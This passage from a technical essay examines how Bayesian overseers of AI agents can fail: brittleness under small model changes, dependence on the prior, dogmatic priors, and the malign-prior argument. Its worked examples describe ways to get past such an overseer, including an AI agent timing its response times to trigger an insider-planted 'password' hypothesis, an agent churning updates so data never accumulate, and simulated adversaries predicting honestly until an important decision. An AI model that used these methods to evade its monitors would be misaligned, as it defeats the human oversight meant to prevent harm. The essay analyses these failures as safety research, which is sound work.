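This kind of robustness means that the posterior barely moves if the change to the model is small enough, but one in a million may not be small enough. The response-time example has a finite set of only 1,000 possible values, and adding a hypothesis with a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ still reversed the verdict. The weight would have to be well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the added hypothesis to be harmless.

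### Are the perturbed models too artificial to matter?

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the mathematics but deny that it has much bearing on Bayesian inference in practice. They illustrate their objection with four measurements, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, drawn from a distribution whose parameter is 0.30. The ordinary posterior estimate is 0.26. Cutting a notch at each of the four points in the distribution for every parameter value below 0.99 pushes the estimate close to 1. The notches eliminate those values and leave only values that fit the data terribly. At 0.99, the chance of four measurements this low is about 10⁻³⁸.

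Wallstrom and Higdon call such models "pre-adapted" to the data. No one would know where to put the notches before seeing the data, or believe in notches placed afterwards. They think the theorems allow far too large a set of alternative models, including many that no statistician would use.

Michael Evans, a statistician who reviewed the companion paper for *Mathematical Reviews*, adds that real measurements always have limited range and precision, so every real statistical problem is finite. He suspects that a paradox that disappears in the finite case comes from excessive mathematical generality. Owhadi and Scovel had already argued that brittleness survives when a fine enough grid replaces the continuous scale. But Evans argues that the precision is fixed in any actual application, so nobody can refine it until the theorem applies. This is a fair criticism of the limiting theorems, but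 the response-time example didn't need the limit.

Owhadi and colleagues reply that data-dependent priors are common. Statisticians routinely test how sensitive a conclusion is by holding the data fixed and looking for the prior that changes the answer most, and that prior always depends on the data. Anyone who rejects the brittleness results because their priors depend on the data would have to reject this kind of sensitivity testing too.

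They also show that brittleness doesn't require anything as odd as a notch. Suppose that every allowed model must give each data point nearly the same probability, to within a factor of *g* either way of some reference value. In their example, the highest estimate is 1/2 before any data, and after *n* data points it is

1 / (1 + g^(−2n))

If *g* is 1.01, so each probability can be off by only about 1%, the highest estimate is 88% after 100 data points and almost exactly 100% after 1,000, even though no single adjustment would look suspicious. If *g* is exactly 1, the estimate stays at 1/2, but then every model predicts the data equally well and the overseer can't learn anything. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

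This is a better reply than the appeal to standard practice, though the 1% error at every data point still has to be in the direction that helps reverse the verdict. An honest modeler's errors mostly wouldn't follow that pattern, but someone who wants a particular verdict can choose errors that do, and doesn't care whether the resulting model looks natural. The critics are therefore largely right about accidental errors, but their argument gives little protection against sabotage.

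Owhadi and Scovel warn about cases in which nobody can check a posterior by repeating the experiment, such as assessments of catastrophic risk. They observe that where Bayesian methods have succeeded, some outside check on their accuracy has usually existed. An overseer whose job is to prevent irreversible harm can't rely on such a check for the verdicts that matter most.

### Do the distances measure the wrong thing?

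Another criticism is that Bayes' rule uses the likelihood of the observed data, which total variation doesn't measure. A narrow notch changes the likelihood of one observation by a factor of a billion while hardly changing the distribution as a whole.

Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, traces brittleness to this mismatch. He proposes a distance that compares the likelihoods at each possible observation, averages the difference over the hypotheses and takes the worst case over observations. With this distance, small changes to the model lead to proportionally small changes in the posterior. He proves a similar bound for changes to the prior:

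change in posterior ≤ (2/Z) × change in prior

Both changes are measured in total variation distance. Z is the average likelihood of the data under the original prior, with the likelihoods scaled so that none exceeds 1.

However, Z shrinks as the data become more informative. In the response-time example, Z is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound is useless unless the change to the prior is smaller than that. Sprungk stresses that sensitivity grows with the amount and precision of the data. His theorem is consistent with the brittleness results and shows how tightly someone would have to control the prior.

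Switching to KL divergence as the distance would exclude only some notches. Wallstrom and Higdon's notches lower the density to zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But if a notch lowers the density by a factor of a billion and covers a millionth of the total probability, the divergence is only about 0.00002 nats.

Owhadi and Scovel object to KL divergence because no finite set of discrete data can confirm that a model is close to the truth in this sense. Assuming such closeness also means assuming that nothing ever happens to which the model gives zero probability, which they think is a lot to assume when certifying a safety-critical system. Later researchers changed the update rule instead, and *On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (2023) proves that one such rule gives stable predictions across a neighborhood of models.

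### Changes made before the data arrive

Because the timing of a change matters so much, Owhadi and Scovel next studied changes made before seeing any data. In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2016), they fix two nearly identical priors, draw the data at random and ask whether the two posteriors will probably stay close as the data accumulate. If the posteriors do so for all small enough changes, the inference is *qualitatively robust*.

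A tiny change to the prior can often stop a Bayesian overseer from converging on the truth. Schwartz's condition requires some prior weight close to the truth in KL divergence, but any positive amount is enough. Suppose a prior gives only a billionth of its weight to the region around the truth, and we move that billionth elsewhere. The total variation distance between the old and new priors is a billionth. The old prior leads to the truth with enough data, but the new one never can, because it gives the region around the truth no weight.

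Nearly identical models can give opposite verdicts even if the original model is correct. Christian Hennig, a statistician commenting on Owhadi and Scovel's *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference–An Update*, found this unremarkable. He asked why anyone would use a prior that gives no weight to a hypothesis that might be true or to its neighbors. Bayesians could avoid such priors, he said, because they "look silly."

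Owhadi and Scovel agreed in part. If the model is correct and its parameters have a limited range, a prior that gives weight to every region can be robust. How robust it is depends on how much weight each region gets. If it takes N small neighborhoods to cover all the possibilities, at least one region of similar size has no more than about 1/N of the weight, and moving that weight elsewhere is enough to make the overseer rule that region out. For one parameter between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, N is about 25. For ten such parameters, N could be around 10¹⁴, so moving one part in 10¹⁴ of the prior could be enough. If the parameters have an unlimited range, no prior is robust in this sense.

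With a misspecified model, the prior need not look silly at all. A smooth prior that covers every hypothesis in the model still gives no weight to a truth outside it. Now mix in a small amount of a second prior that does cover the truth:

new prior = (1 − ε) × old prior + ε × prior around the truth

The new prior satisfies Schwartz's condition however small ε is, and its posterior converges to the truth. The old prior's posterior stays at least as far from the truth as the closest hypothesis in the model. Sensitivity helps here because a tiny change repairs the prior, as adding the fair-coin hypothesis did in the earlier coin example. But someone must know roughly where the truth lies, or else spread the extra weight over a much broader class.

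These results also matter for engineers who approximate an ideal overseer. Suppose they save memory by deleting every hypothesis whose posterior probability is below one in a trillion, and the deleted probabilities add up to less than one in a billion. The approximation is then very close to the exact posterior in total variation. But if a deleted hypothesis correctly predicted late sabotage, the overseer can't recover it when the sabotage starts. Owhadi and Scovel make the general point that an approximation that is accurate in total variation at one step can still ruin the conclusions after later updates.

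### Late access or an early password

To exploit brittleness as the original theorems describe it, an adversary must change the model after seeing the data. An outsider who only supplies data can't do this, and neither can an AI agent that has no access to the overseer's code. An insider might, especially if the developers regularly revise the model. Developers will want to add hypotheses when the existing ones fit badly, and by then they have seen the data. One safeguard is to decide in advance how to weight new hypotheses, for example by giving less weight to those with longer descriptions. A hypothesis that contains a long list of past observations would then get less weight because the list makes its description longer.

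An adversary who can't change the model after the data arrive can plant a hypothesis beforehand and then produce data to match it. Suppose an insider adds a hypothesis with a prior weight of 10⁻⁶. Under this hypothesis, the agent's next response times will end in certain three-digit numbers, and everything the agent proposes is harmless. The ordinary model gives each ending a probability of one in 1,000. The agent knows the list and times its responses to match. After two matches the odds are even, and after four they are a million to one in favor of the planted hypothesis.

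The list works like a password. The agent needs to control only a trivial detail of its own behavior, and every record the overseer receives is true. The one-in-a-million limit from Ville's inequality no longer helps, because it depends on the response times coming from the ordinary model.

An overseer with a broad enough class of hypotheses would also consider the hypothesis that the agent sends the same numbers to win approval for something destructive. That hypothesis predicts the numbers as well as the planted one does, so the response times can't change the odds between the two.

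## How much depends on the choice of prior?

Honest developers have to choose the overseer's prior, just as the insider who planted a password did, and two careful teams could choose very differently. Under a certain condition, the choice matters less as evidence accumulates, and people who start with very different priors end up agreeing. Bayesians usually respond to worries about the choice by saying that priors *wash out* in this way, but the agreement may come too late to help an overseer.

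### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem in 1962. It concerns two Bayesians who see the same endless stream of evidence. The first one's prior is *absolutely continuous* with respect to the second's if, whenever the second gives an event probability zero, the first does too. In that case, the first Bayesian is certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. If each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both Bayesians are certain of this.

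QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a proof based on the ratio of the first Bayesian's probability for the data so far to the second's. This ratio is a martingale under the second Bayesian's probabilities, so it converges, and the first Bayesian is certain that its limit is positive. New data would keep moving the ratio if the two still disagreed about the future, so once it has settled, they must agree.

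The theorem also applies when the "first Bayesian" is the truth, so an overseer that gives the true theory some positive weight will merge with it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains this and also shows that if some forecaster merges with every theory in a class, then so does a Bayesian average over countably many of those theories. Giving up Bayesian prediction therefore wouldn't let an overseer merge with a wider class of theories.

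But merging can be slow. In QuantEcon's example, two people watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. If heads stood for harm and the agent were harmless, the first person's estimate of the chance of harm would fall below 5% after 12 harmless actions, and the second's only after 152.

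Agreement takes longest when one prior gives very little weight to the truth. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins drawn from the first person's prior. The five that took longest to produce agreement all landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, a range the second person had considered almost impossible. Many of the harms an overseer exists to prevent are at least that rare.

Absolute continuity is also a stronger condition than it looks. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that it has little to do with how far apart two people's opinions start. Probabilities of 99% and 1% for the same event are compatible with it, but one in a million and zero are not. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary. Nielsen and Stewart show that without it, a Bayesian who can learn from the same evidence as another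 must expect their opinions either to merge or to *polarize*, meaning that the distance between them approaches its maximum. The Bayesian must give polarization a positive probability.

Overseers can polarize over a short stretch of evidence without such extreme priors. In a version of one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, a light on a machine is equally likely to come on green or red, and one of the colors means danger. One overseer gives a 10% chance that the dangerous color is green, and another gives 90%. Before the light comes on, both put the chance of danger at 50%. When it comes on green, their estimates become 10% and 90%. Danenberg (2025) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that public evidence can also drive Bayesians to opposite extremes on several issues at once and keep them there.

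### The same data, opposite verdicts

In the next example neither prior rules anything out, and the data are plentiful, yet the prior still decides the verdict.

Suppose an AI agent has written an update for a hospital's drug pumps, and the overseer has to judge whether the update shifts the doses. Testers measure 10,000 doses, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 milligram. The doses average 0.03 milligrams too high. The random error in that average has a standard deviation of 0.01 milligrams, so the result is three standard deviations from zero (z = 3). If the update had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 0.3% of the time.

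The overseer starts with even odds on whether there is a shift. It also needs a prior for the size of the shift, if there is one. Suppose it uses a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation τ, the prior's *width*. With *n* measurements, the data favor "no shift" over "shift" by a factor of

√(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ² / (1 + nτ²)]

Statisticians call this ratio a *Bayes factor*. It depends heavily on τ:

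| Width τ, in milligrams | What the data favor | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A shift, by 8.6 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 | No shift, by 1.1 to 1 | 47% |
| 10 | No shift, by 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 20 | No shift, by 22 to 1 | 4% |

An overseer with a 5% limit would refuse the update in the first three cases and approve it in the last.

A wide prior spreads its probability over shifts of many milligrams, so it gives very little to shifts near 0.03 milligrams. An observed average of 0.03 is then improbable under both theories, but more so under "shift" than under "no shift". If there is a shift, all four priors lead to an estimate of about 0.03 milligrams, so the width makes almost no difference to its estimated size. The width does affect how probable it is that there is a shift at all, which is what the overseer has to judge.

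Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proves that every result with z above 1 has exactly one *flip point*, a prior width at which the data favor neither side. Under any wider prior, the data favor no effect. The flip point is at a greater width when z is larger. In the pump example, it is about 0.90 milligrams. The problem also arises in small studies. With 50 measurements and z = 2, the data favor an effect under a prior of width 0.8 and no effect under one of width 1.5. A default prior in widely used statistical software, which has a somewhat different shape, is almost exactly at the flip point for those data.

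Harold Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. Lindley held z fixed while the number of measurements grew. With z at 1.96 and 16,818 measurements, a conventional test rejects "no effect" at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who started with even odds is 95% sure that there is no effect. Robert (2013) argues in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that this isn't paradoxical, because someone who spreads belief over every conceivable effect has no definite alternative and so no grounds for choosing it. He concludes that a Bayesian test needs a realistic model of the effect. An overseer's developers must therefore know roughly how large a harm to look for.

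Robert also notes that the Bayes factor is still consistent, because z grows with the number of measurements when an effect is real. If the update really shifts doses by 0.03 milligrams, 40,000 measurements will typically give a z of about 6. The odds then favor a shift by about 33,000 to 1 even with the prior of width 10, and by about 3 million to 1 with the prior of width 0.1. These odds differ by a factor of about 95, just as they did after 10,000 measurements. More measurements won't remove this factor, but if the shift is real, the odds will eventually favor it under either prior.

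### A prior that is meant to remove the choice

Ray Solomonoff proposed a *universal prior* in 1964, partly to avoid such choices. It covers every theory that a computer program can express, and it halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its program. But a program's length depends on the programming language, so each language has a different universal prior.

The usual defense is the *invariance theorem*. Suppose language U can run any program written in language V once someone adds a translator *c* bits long. Then for any data *x*, the two universal priors satisfy

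M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x)

An overseer that uses U therefore has a total log loss at most *c* × ln 2 nats higher than one that uses V. The constant *c* doesn't depend on the data, so the extra loss per observation shrinks to zero as the number of observations grows.

Over any finite stretch, however, the constant can exceed all the information the data could provide. A 10,000-bit translator is little more than a kilobyte long, but the theorem then allows about 6,900 nats of extra loss, enough for about 690 additional confident errors at 10 nats each.

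Sterkenburg stresses that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the constant becomes unimportant as the data grow. But if we start with the data, we can choose two languages that disagree about them by any amount.

For example, suppose that the destructive and ordinary theories of the program from the hospital example each take 100 bits in a typical language. We can invent a rigged language in which the ordinary theory takes a single bit and every other theory needs 1,000 extra bits in front. The prior odds against the destructive theory are then 2¹⁰⁹⁹ to 1. If the destructive theory is true, bringing the odds to even takes about 560 test runs on average, compared with three or four when starting from a 1% prior. The rigged language can still express every theory, and the invariance theorem still holds for it.

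### Priors that an agent never unlearns

Prediction has an invariance theorem, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can't have one. AIXI is an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It has unlimited computing power and a universal prior over environments, and it takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter built universal priors that make it behave absurdly.

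With the *indifference prior*, every policy is optimal for AIXI. Suppose AIXI has two possible actions at each step and a lifetime of *m* steps. In the rigged language, every program begins with *m* bits, one for each step. A bit of 1 means that the environment swaps the effects of the agent's two actions at that step. All patterns of swaps are equally likely, and earlier steps reveal nothing about later swaps, so neither action is ever better than the other. This construction needs a language with no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

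The *dogmatic prior* needs much less. Choose any policy π that a computer can follow, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Now add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

While the agent follows π, the two parts make identical predictions, so their odds stay at 1 to ε however much data arrives. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so if ε is 0.01, the agent expects to earn at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01, by departing from π, even if departing would really bring the highest possible reward. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01, and it never finds out whether the threat was real.

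Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. They add that the result applies to Bayesian agents in general. One exception is a class of environments where the agent can always recover from a mistake, provided it looks far enough ahead.

Requiring Pareto optimality does not rule out bad priors. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses, which once looked like a point in its favor. But Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that never does anything. If a rival policy does better in some environment, the two policies must choose different actions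 at some point. Some computable environment leads to that point, then rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

### Does an overseer act?

These failures come from a lack of exploration. A pure predictor sees what happens whatever it forecasts, so no threat can keep it from learning. Its log-loss bound holds for every universal prior. Leike and Hutter note that even AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly. For a predictor, the closest equivalent of the indifference prior is a language whose shortest program is longer than *m* bits, which leaves no guarantee of fewer than *m* errors.

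An overseer never sees the results of the actions it refuses. A prior that treats every procedure outside an approved list as disastrous would make it refuse all of them, and nothing would ever correct the prior. A company could use such a prior to shut out its competitors.

A dogmatic prior could also push an overseer towards approval. In LawZero's toxin example, the Scientist AI guardrail would withhold the answer if releasing it carried a 30% chance of harm and silence only 1%. Suppose half the prior goes to a theory that agrees with the ordinary one until the guardrail first stays silent, then predicts certain disaster. The chance of harm from silence becomes 50.5%, so releasing the answer looks safer. Because the guardrail doesn't stay silent, it never tests the theory. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a neutral prior, but without that requirement the guardrail could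 be misled even if all its records were true.

The standard solution is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent whose average performance approaches the best possible under any universal prior. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An overseer meant to protect people can't explore this way, because it would sometimes have to approve actions that it expects to harm them.

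Ideally, the prior would use a natural programming language that nobody had rigged. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to identify one in 2010 by asking which languages others can imitate with the shortest programs, and proved that this method gives no answer. Another idea is to require short translators to and from a trusted reference language. This would catch the indifference prior, which needs *m* extra bits to run ordinary programs. But it could miss a dogmatic prior, which needs only 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. This approach also requires somebody to choose the reference language.

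### Is simplicity more than a convention?

Defenders of universal priors can argue that some programming languages are plainly more natural than others, and that favoring programs that are short in those languages is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Solomonoff called his approach a "gold standard" for induction. Nobody can compute it exactly, but engineers can approximate it, and the approximation improves as they allow longer programs and more computing time. Some evidence from machine learning also supports this preference for simplicity. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, found that neural networks with random parameters are strongly biased towards computing simple functions. They argue that this bias would help explain why trained networks do well on real data, which also tend to have simple structure.

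Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports the preference for simplicity. A universal prior succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable theory, and the proof that it succeeds still works if the weights of theories have nothing to do with the length of their descriptions. Any prior also favors short descriptions in some language, since one can design a language that gives short names to the theories it gives the most weight. Calling a theory simple in that language just means that the prior favors it.

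He makes a similar objection to the gold standard. Any forecasting program counts as an approximation to the universal prior for some language, so the advice to approximate one excludes no program. An approximation that a computer can run also loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, by Putnam's argument. The predictions of two such approximations may never converge, even if a computable process generates the data. He regards the finding about neural networks as interesting evidence about one particular bias and the start of an explanation for their success, but he doesn't think it shows that there is a single correct simplicity prior.

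Sterkenburg's objection is convincing as a point about justification, because nothing in the mathematics shows that the true theory of an AI agent is short. But a simplicity prior can be useful without that justification. If developers fix the language in advance, and whoever chose it was honest, the prior still guards against hypotheses written to fit the data.

### Who could exploit the choice

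Whoever chooses the prior, or the language that defines it, is best placed to exploit it. They don't need access to the data, and their choice can look reasonable. In the pump example, changing the width from 0.1 to 20 milligrams lowers the probability of a shift from 90% to 4%. A developer could defend the wider prior as a modest choice that avoids guessing how large the shift might be. Reviewers can guard against this by computing the flip point and checking whether a sensible prior could lie on the other side of it. This is easy for a single width but harder for a universal prior, where a bias could be hidden in any of infinitely many places.

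Someone who only knows the prior can exploit it too, as long as data are scarce. Suppose the overseer uses a prior with a width of 10 milligrams and approves any update that it thinks has less than a 5% chance of shifting doses. An agent that knows this could write an update that shifts doses by 0.02 milligrams. The overseer would approve this update about 79% of the time after 10,000 measurements, but only about 0.1% of the time after 100,000. The agent therefore has a reason to change the update often enough that no version ever gets 100,000 measurements. More generally, the overseer stays dependent on its prior if an agent keeps proposing new kinds of action.

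## Could some hypotheses inside the prior be adversaries?

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior could contain adversaries even if nobody rigged it. The prior gives weight to short programs, some of which describe whole universes, and some of those universes would produce intelligent beings who want to influence the overseer's decisions. Researchers call a prior *malign* if beings like these control a large share of its predictions.

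*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail and collects objections to it. The argument is informal. Nobody has computed the weights of the hypotheses it compares, and nobody could compute them exactly for a universal prior, so every number of bits cited in this debate is a guess or an illustration.

### A roundabout way to predict

Suppose someone uses a universal prior to predict what a person will type next. Xu lists four kinds of program that could do this:

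- Simulate the person and their immediate surroundings.
- Simulate the whole Earth and read off what the person types.
- Simulate our whole universe from its beginning and read off what the person types.
- Simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and read off what the person types in their simulation.

A universal prior weights a program by its length, regardless of how long it takes to run. A whole universe can therefore be simpler to describe than the Earth. The universe may have started in a state that takes few bits to describe, while a description of the Earth would have to list a huge number of particular facts. Locating the person inside the simulated universe takes additional bits. The fourth kind of program could be shorter still if the other universe is simpler than ours.

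Xu compares this to an invented programming language where programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary code inside quotation marks and add one command that runs it. If the designers had built safety features into the language, these short programs would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that produces the overseer's data might do so by simulating another universe, so its output would depend on the plans of whoever lives there.

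### The premises

1. **Some very simple universes contain intelligent life.** Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In a suitable language the rule takes about 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading out data, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. That a pattern this small could lead to intelligent life is a guess, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.
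2. **Some of the inhabitants want influence elsewhere.** If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their behavior affects the predictions of anyone who uses a universal prior. They might care about what happens in other universes, or want resources there. Few of them need to act on this. In *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, a later exchange with Michael Cohen, Christiano points out that a civilization that makes the attempt with a probability of only 1% gives up about 7 bits.
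3. **They can reproduce the overseer's data.** They simulate many other universes and look for places where someone is about to make an important decision with a universal prior. They work out what data that person will have, and write the same data wherever a short program would be likely to read it, such as one particular cell sampled at regular intervals. After the data they write the continuation that they want the person to expect.
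4. **The whole description is about as short as the honest one.** The honest hypothesis describes our universe and says where in it to find the overseer's data. The malign hypothesis only has to be short by comparison with this, not short in absolute terms.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A program can produce a universe that contains a simulation of ours by describing only some simple laws and a starting state. The inhabitants, the simulation and the plan all develop from these as the program runs. The program can therefore be simple, even though such a universe sounds more complicated than ours alone.

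### Counting the bits

The honest hypothesis has to specify which data in our universe is the overseer's, since a data stream could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Xu guesses that an overseer's data must contain at least a megabyte (8 million bits) of information to establish that somebody is using a particular universal prior for an important decision.

The inhabitants of the other universe look only at important decisions, not at stars and dust, and only at decisions made with a version of the prior in which their own universe is simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these restrictions narrow the possibilities by 30 to 40 bits, a saving that Xu and others call the *anthropic update*.

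Here is an invented comparison that uses the lower figure:

| What the program has to specify | Honest hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A universe | 300 bits | 260 bits |
| Which data stream to output | 8,000,000 bits | 7,999,970 bits |
| A place where the inhabitants can write | None | 40 bits |
| The inhabitants' decision to try (1 in 1,000) | None | 10 bits |
| **Total** | **8,000,300 bits** | **8,000,280 bits** |

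Each bit halves a program's weight, so an advantage of 20 bits gives odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favor of the malign hypothesis. If specifying a place to write took 80 bits instead of 40, the odds would be about a million to one against it. Which hypothesis is favored therefore depends on a difference of 20 bits between two totals of about 8 million bits, and nobody can estimate either total nearly that accurately.

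### Accurate until it matters

Suppose this overseer has to judge whether installing a program will erase a hospital's records. The honest hypothesis puts the chance at 60%. The malign hypothesis has predicted every earlier observation equally well, so the evidence has left the odds at a million to one in its favor. The malign hypothesis now predicts that the records will be safe, so the overseer puts the chance of harm below one in a million and approves the program.

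If the program does erase the records, the malign hypothesis loses its weight and the overseer returns to the honest one. The mistake makes the overseer's log loss about 14 nats higher than the honest hypothesis's, which is well within the log-loss bound for a hypothesis a megabyte long.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then switches needs no extra code to specify the switch. The program's inhabitants decide for themselves to predict well until an important decision comes up. Because this choice is a consequence of the program, it adds to the program's length only the bits needed to account for the choice's improbability.

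### Doesn't enough data rule them out?

The performance guarantee seems to refute this concern. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states that a universal mixture that has seen enough observations from a computable process will predict the rest accurately. A hypothesis loses weight whenever its inhabitants mispredict, and if they never mispredict, they don't distort the mixture's predictions. With unlimited data, they would therefore have no way to keep misleading the overseer.

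But the guarantee limits the number of errors, not their timing. The inhabitants would save their false predictions for decisions that matter, above all those where the overseer never learns the outcome, for example because the action was refused or nobody recorded the harm.

Developers could close this gap if they could train the overseer on examples of every kind of important decision, with the right answers, and if the inhabitants could not tell these examples from real decisions. The second condition would be hard to meet, because the inhabitants are assumed to have simulated the developers' history.

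The guarantee also fails once people act on the verdicts of an exact universal predictor, because their world is then no longer computable. Bengio and colleagues handle a related difficulty in the Scientist AI by treating each released prediction as a value set from outside. The Predictor can then work out the effects of releasing a prediction and take them into account, but this doesn't change which hypotheses have the most weight.

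### Could the inhabitants work out what to do?

The universal prior is uncomputable, and the inhabitants live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the prior or fully simulate anyone who uses it. Even an approximate simulation would have to run all the short programs, including the one they live in. It would contain a slower copy of itself, which would contain an even slower copy, and it would never catch up with the moment they need to know about.

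One reply is that influence doesn't require exact knowledge. A job applicant can guess what will impress an interviewer without simulating the interviewer's brain. The inhabitants also need to simulate our history only up to the first time someone consults the prior, and until then our world may be computable. Every answer the prior gives afterwards looks like random noise to any program, so it adds the same number of bits to the honest and malign hypotheses. If this reply works, such an overseer is most vulnerable to manipulation the first time it is used for something important.

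Cohen raised a different difficulty in the exchange with Christiano. A program's instructions for producing output are separate from its instructions for running the simulated universe, and nothing inside that universe gives any evidence about the output instructions. Cohen's example is a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence would reduce. They could only guess whether anything reads what they choose to write on.

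Christiano accepts that the inhabitants would be guessing and would never get feedback. But most possible output rules produce garbage, and the inhabitants can ignore those. They can also write on many channels at once, for example by arranging matter in star-sized clumps, running experiments at energies that never occur in nature, or building a quadrillion cameras. The honest hypothesis has the same problem, because its output rule has to read one particular camera or hard drive that nobody designed for the purpose. Christiano challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading such a camera that is simpler than every rule for reading something the inhabitants control.

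Christiano has the stronger argument on one point, that the comparison must be with the honest hypothesis rather than with perfect knowledge. He also concedes that the honest hypothesis has two advantages, though he considers both small. An ordinary camera appears earlier in history than a vast engineering project, and its surroundings contain less that a rule looking for something interesting could pick out instead. Neither he nor Cohen can show how large these effects are.

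### Finding the overseer and the moment

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, looks more closely at how much information a program needs to locate the overseer. He calls our universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. He originally objected that Adversaria's program also has to locate our planet, so it needs just as much information. He now thinks it needs less for this step, because Adversaria is full of intelligent life that cares about decision-makers, so "a planet with a decision-maker on it" has a short description there. He is unsure whether this makes up for the information needed to specify Adversaria's laws of physics.

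Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, makes the stronger claim that if Adversaria has the same laws as our universe but a different starting state, and runs a trillion simulations of us, each simulation should have about the same weight as the real Predictoria, so together they would far outweigh it. This assumes that picking out one simulation takes no more bits than picking out the real planet, but telling a trillion simulations apart takes about 40 bits by itself.

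Wyeth adds that the hypothesis must also specify when Adversaria intervenes. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. For instance, fewer than 1,024 can be described in under 10 bits. As time passes without an intervention, the moments with short descriptions run out, and Predictoria should gradually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wei Dai replies that Adversaria can shut down each simulation after its intervention and start a new one from an untouched copy, so the supply of simulations never runs out. Wyeth thinks his own point is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because the learning is very slow and fear of Adversaria could affect important decisions for many years.

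He lists further obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without the program specifying it. This probably has to happen early, because a late moment can take many bits to specify. (Most huge numbers have no very short description, but some do, and Xu thinks for this reason that late moments take few bits to specify.) The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need enormous computing power. They may have to coordinate with rivals whom they can't fully simulate. Our universe must be computable, and we must be able to reason about theirs well enough for their threats and promises to affect us.

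Xu argues that if many civilizations competed for influence, their efforts would not necessarily cancel out, because the simplest civilization has exponentially more weight than the more complicated ones and may dominate any particular decision. If a hundred were equally powerful, each could try to exert influence with a probability of 1%, and Christiano expects that they would bargain rather than waste resources competing.

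### Real but small?

Charlie Steiner, whose 2022 post appears in the index *Malign Prior Arguments*, accepts that the universal prior is malign but doesn't consider this a big deal. There is a good case for this view. An ideal overseer runs every program to the end, including those that simulate universes for billions of years. No real machine could run even one of these simulations, and reasoning about the inhabitants of these universes without running the program would be extremely hard. Anyone who designed a prior for practical use would also penalize slow programs heavily, so the inhabitants could influence only a prior that nobody uses.

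Xu and Wyeth both take the argument seriously, but Xu says it might not be relevant in the real world, and Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. However, Xu also notes that Christiano applied much the same reasoning to the implicit prior of neural networks and concluded that such networks could generalize catastrophically.

Approximating the ideal posterior more closely normally makes an overseer safer, but if that posterior is malign, an overseer could be safe only because its approximation is poor. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor can model agents, and forecast the effects of its own answers, while still giving an honest estimate of the posterior. An honest estimate doesn't help if the posterior itself is the problem. They also argue that a malign theory would show up in the Predictor's explanations. This defense is more relevant, since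 a human reader would notice an explanation that mentioned simulators, but it depends on the explanations including the theory's deepest assumptions as well as its predictions about the hospital.

### A reasoner that leaves itself out

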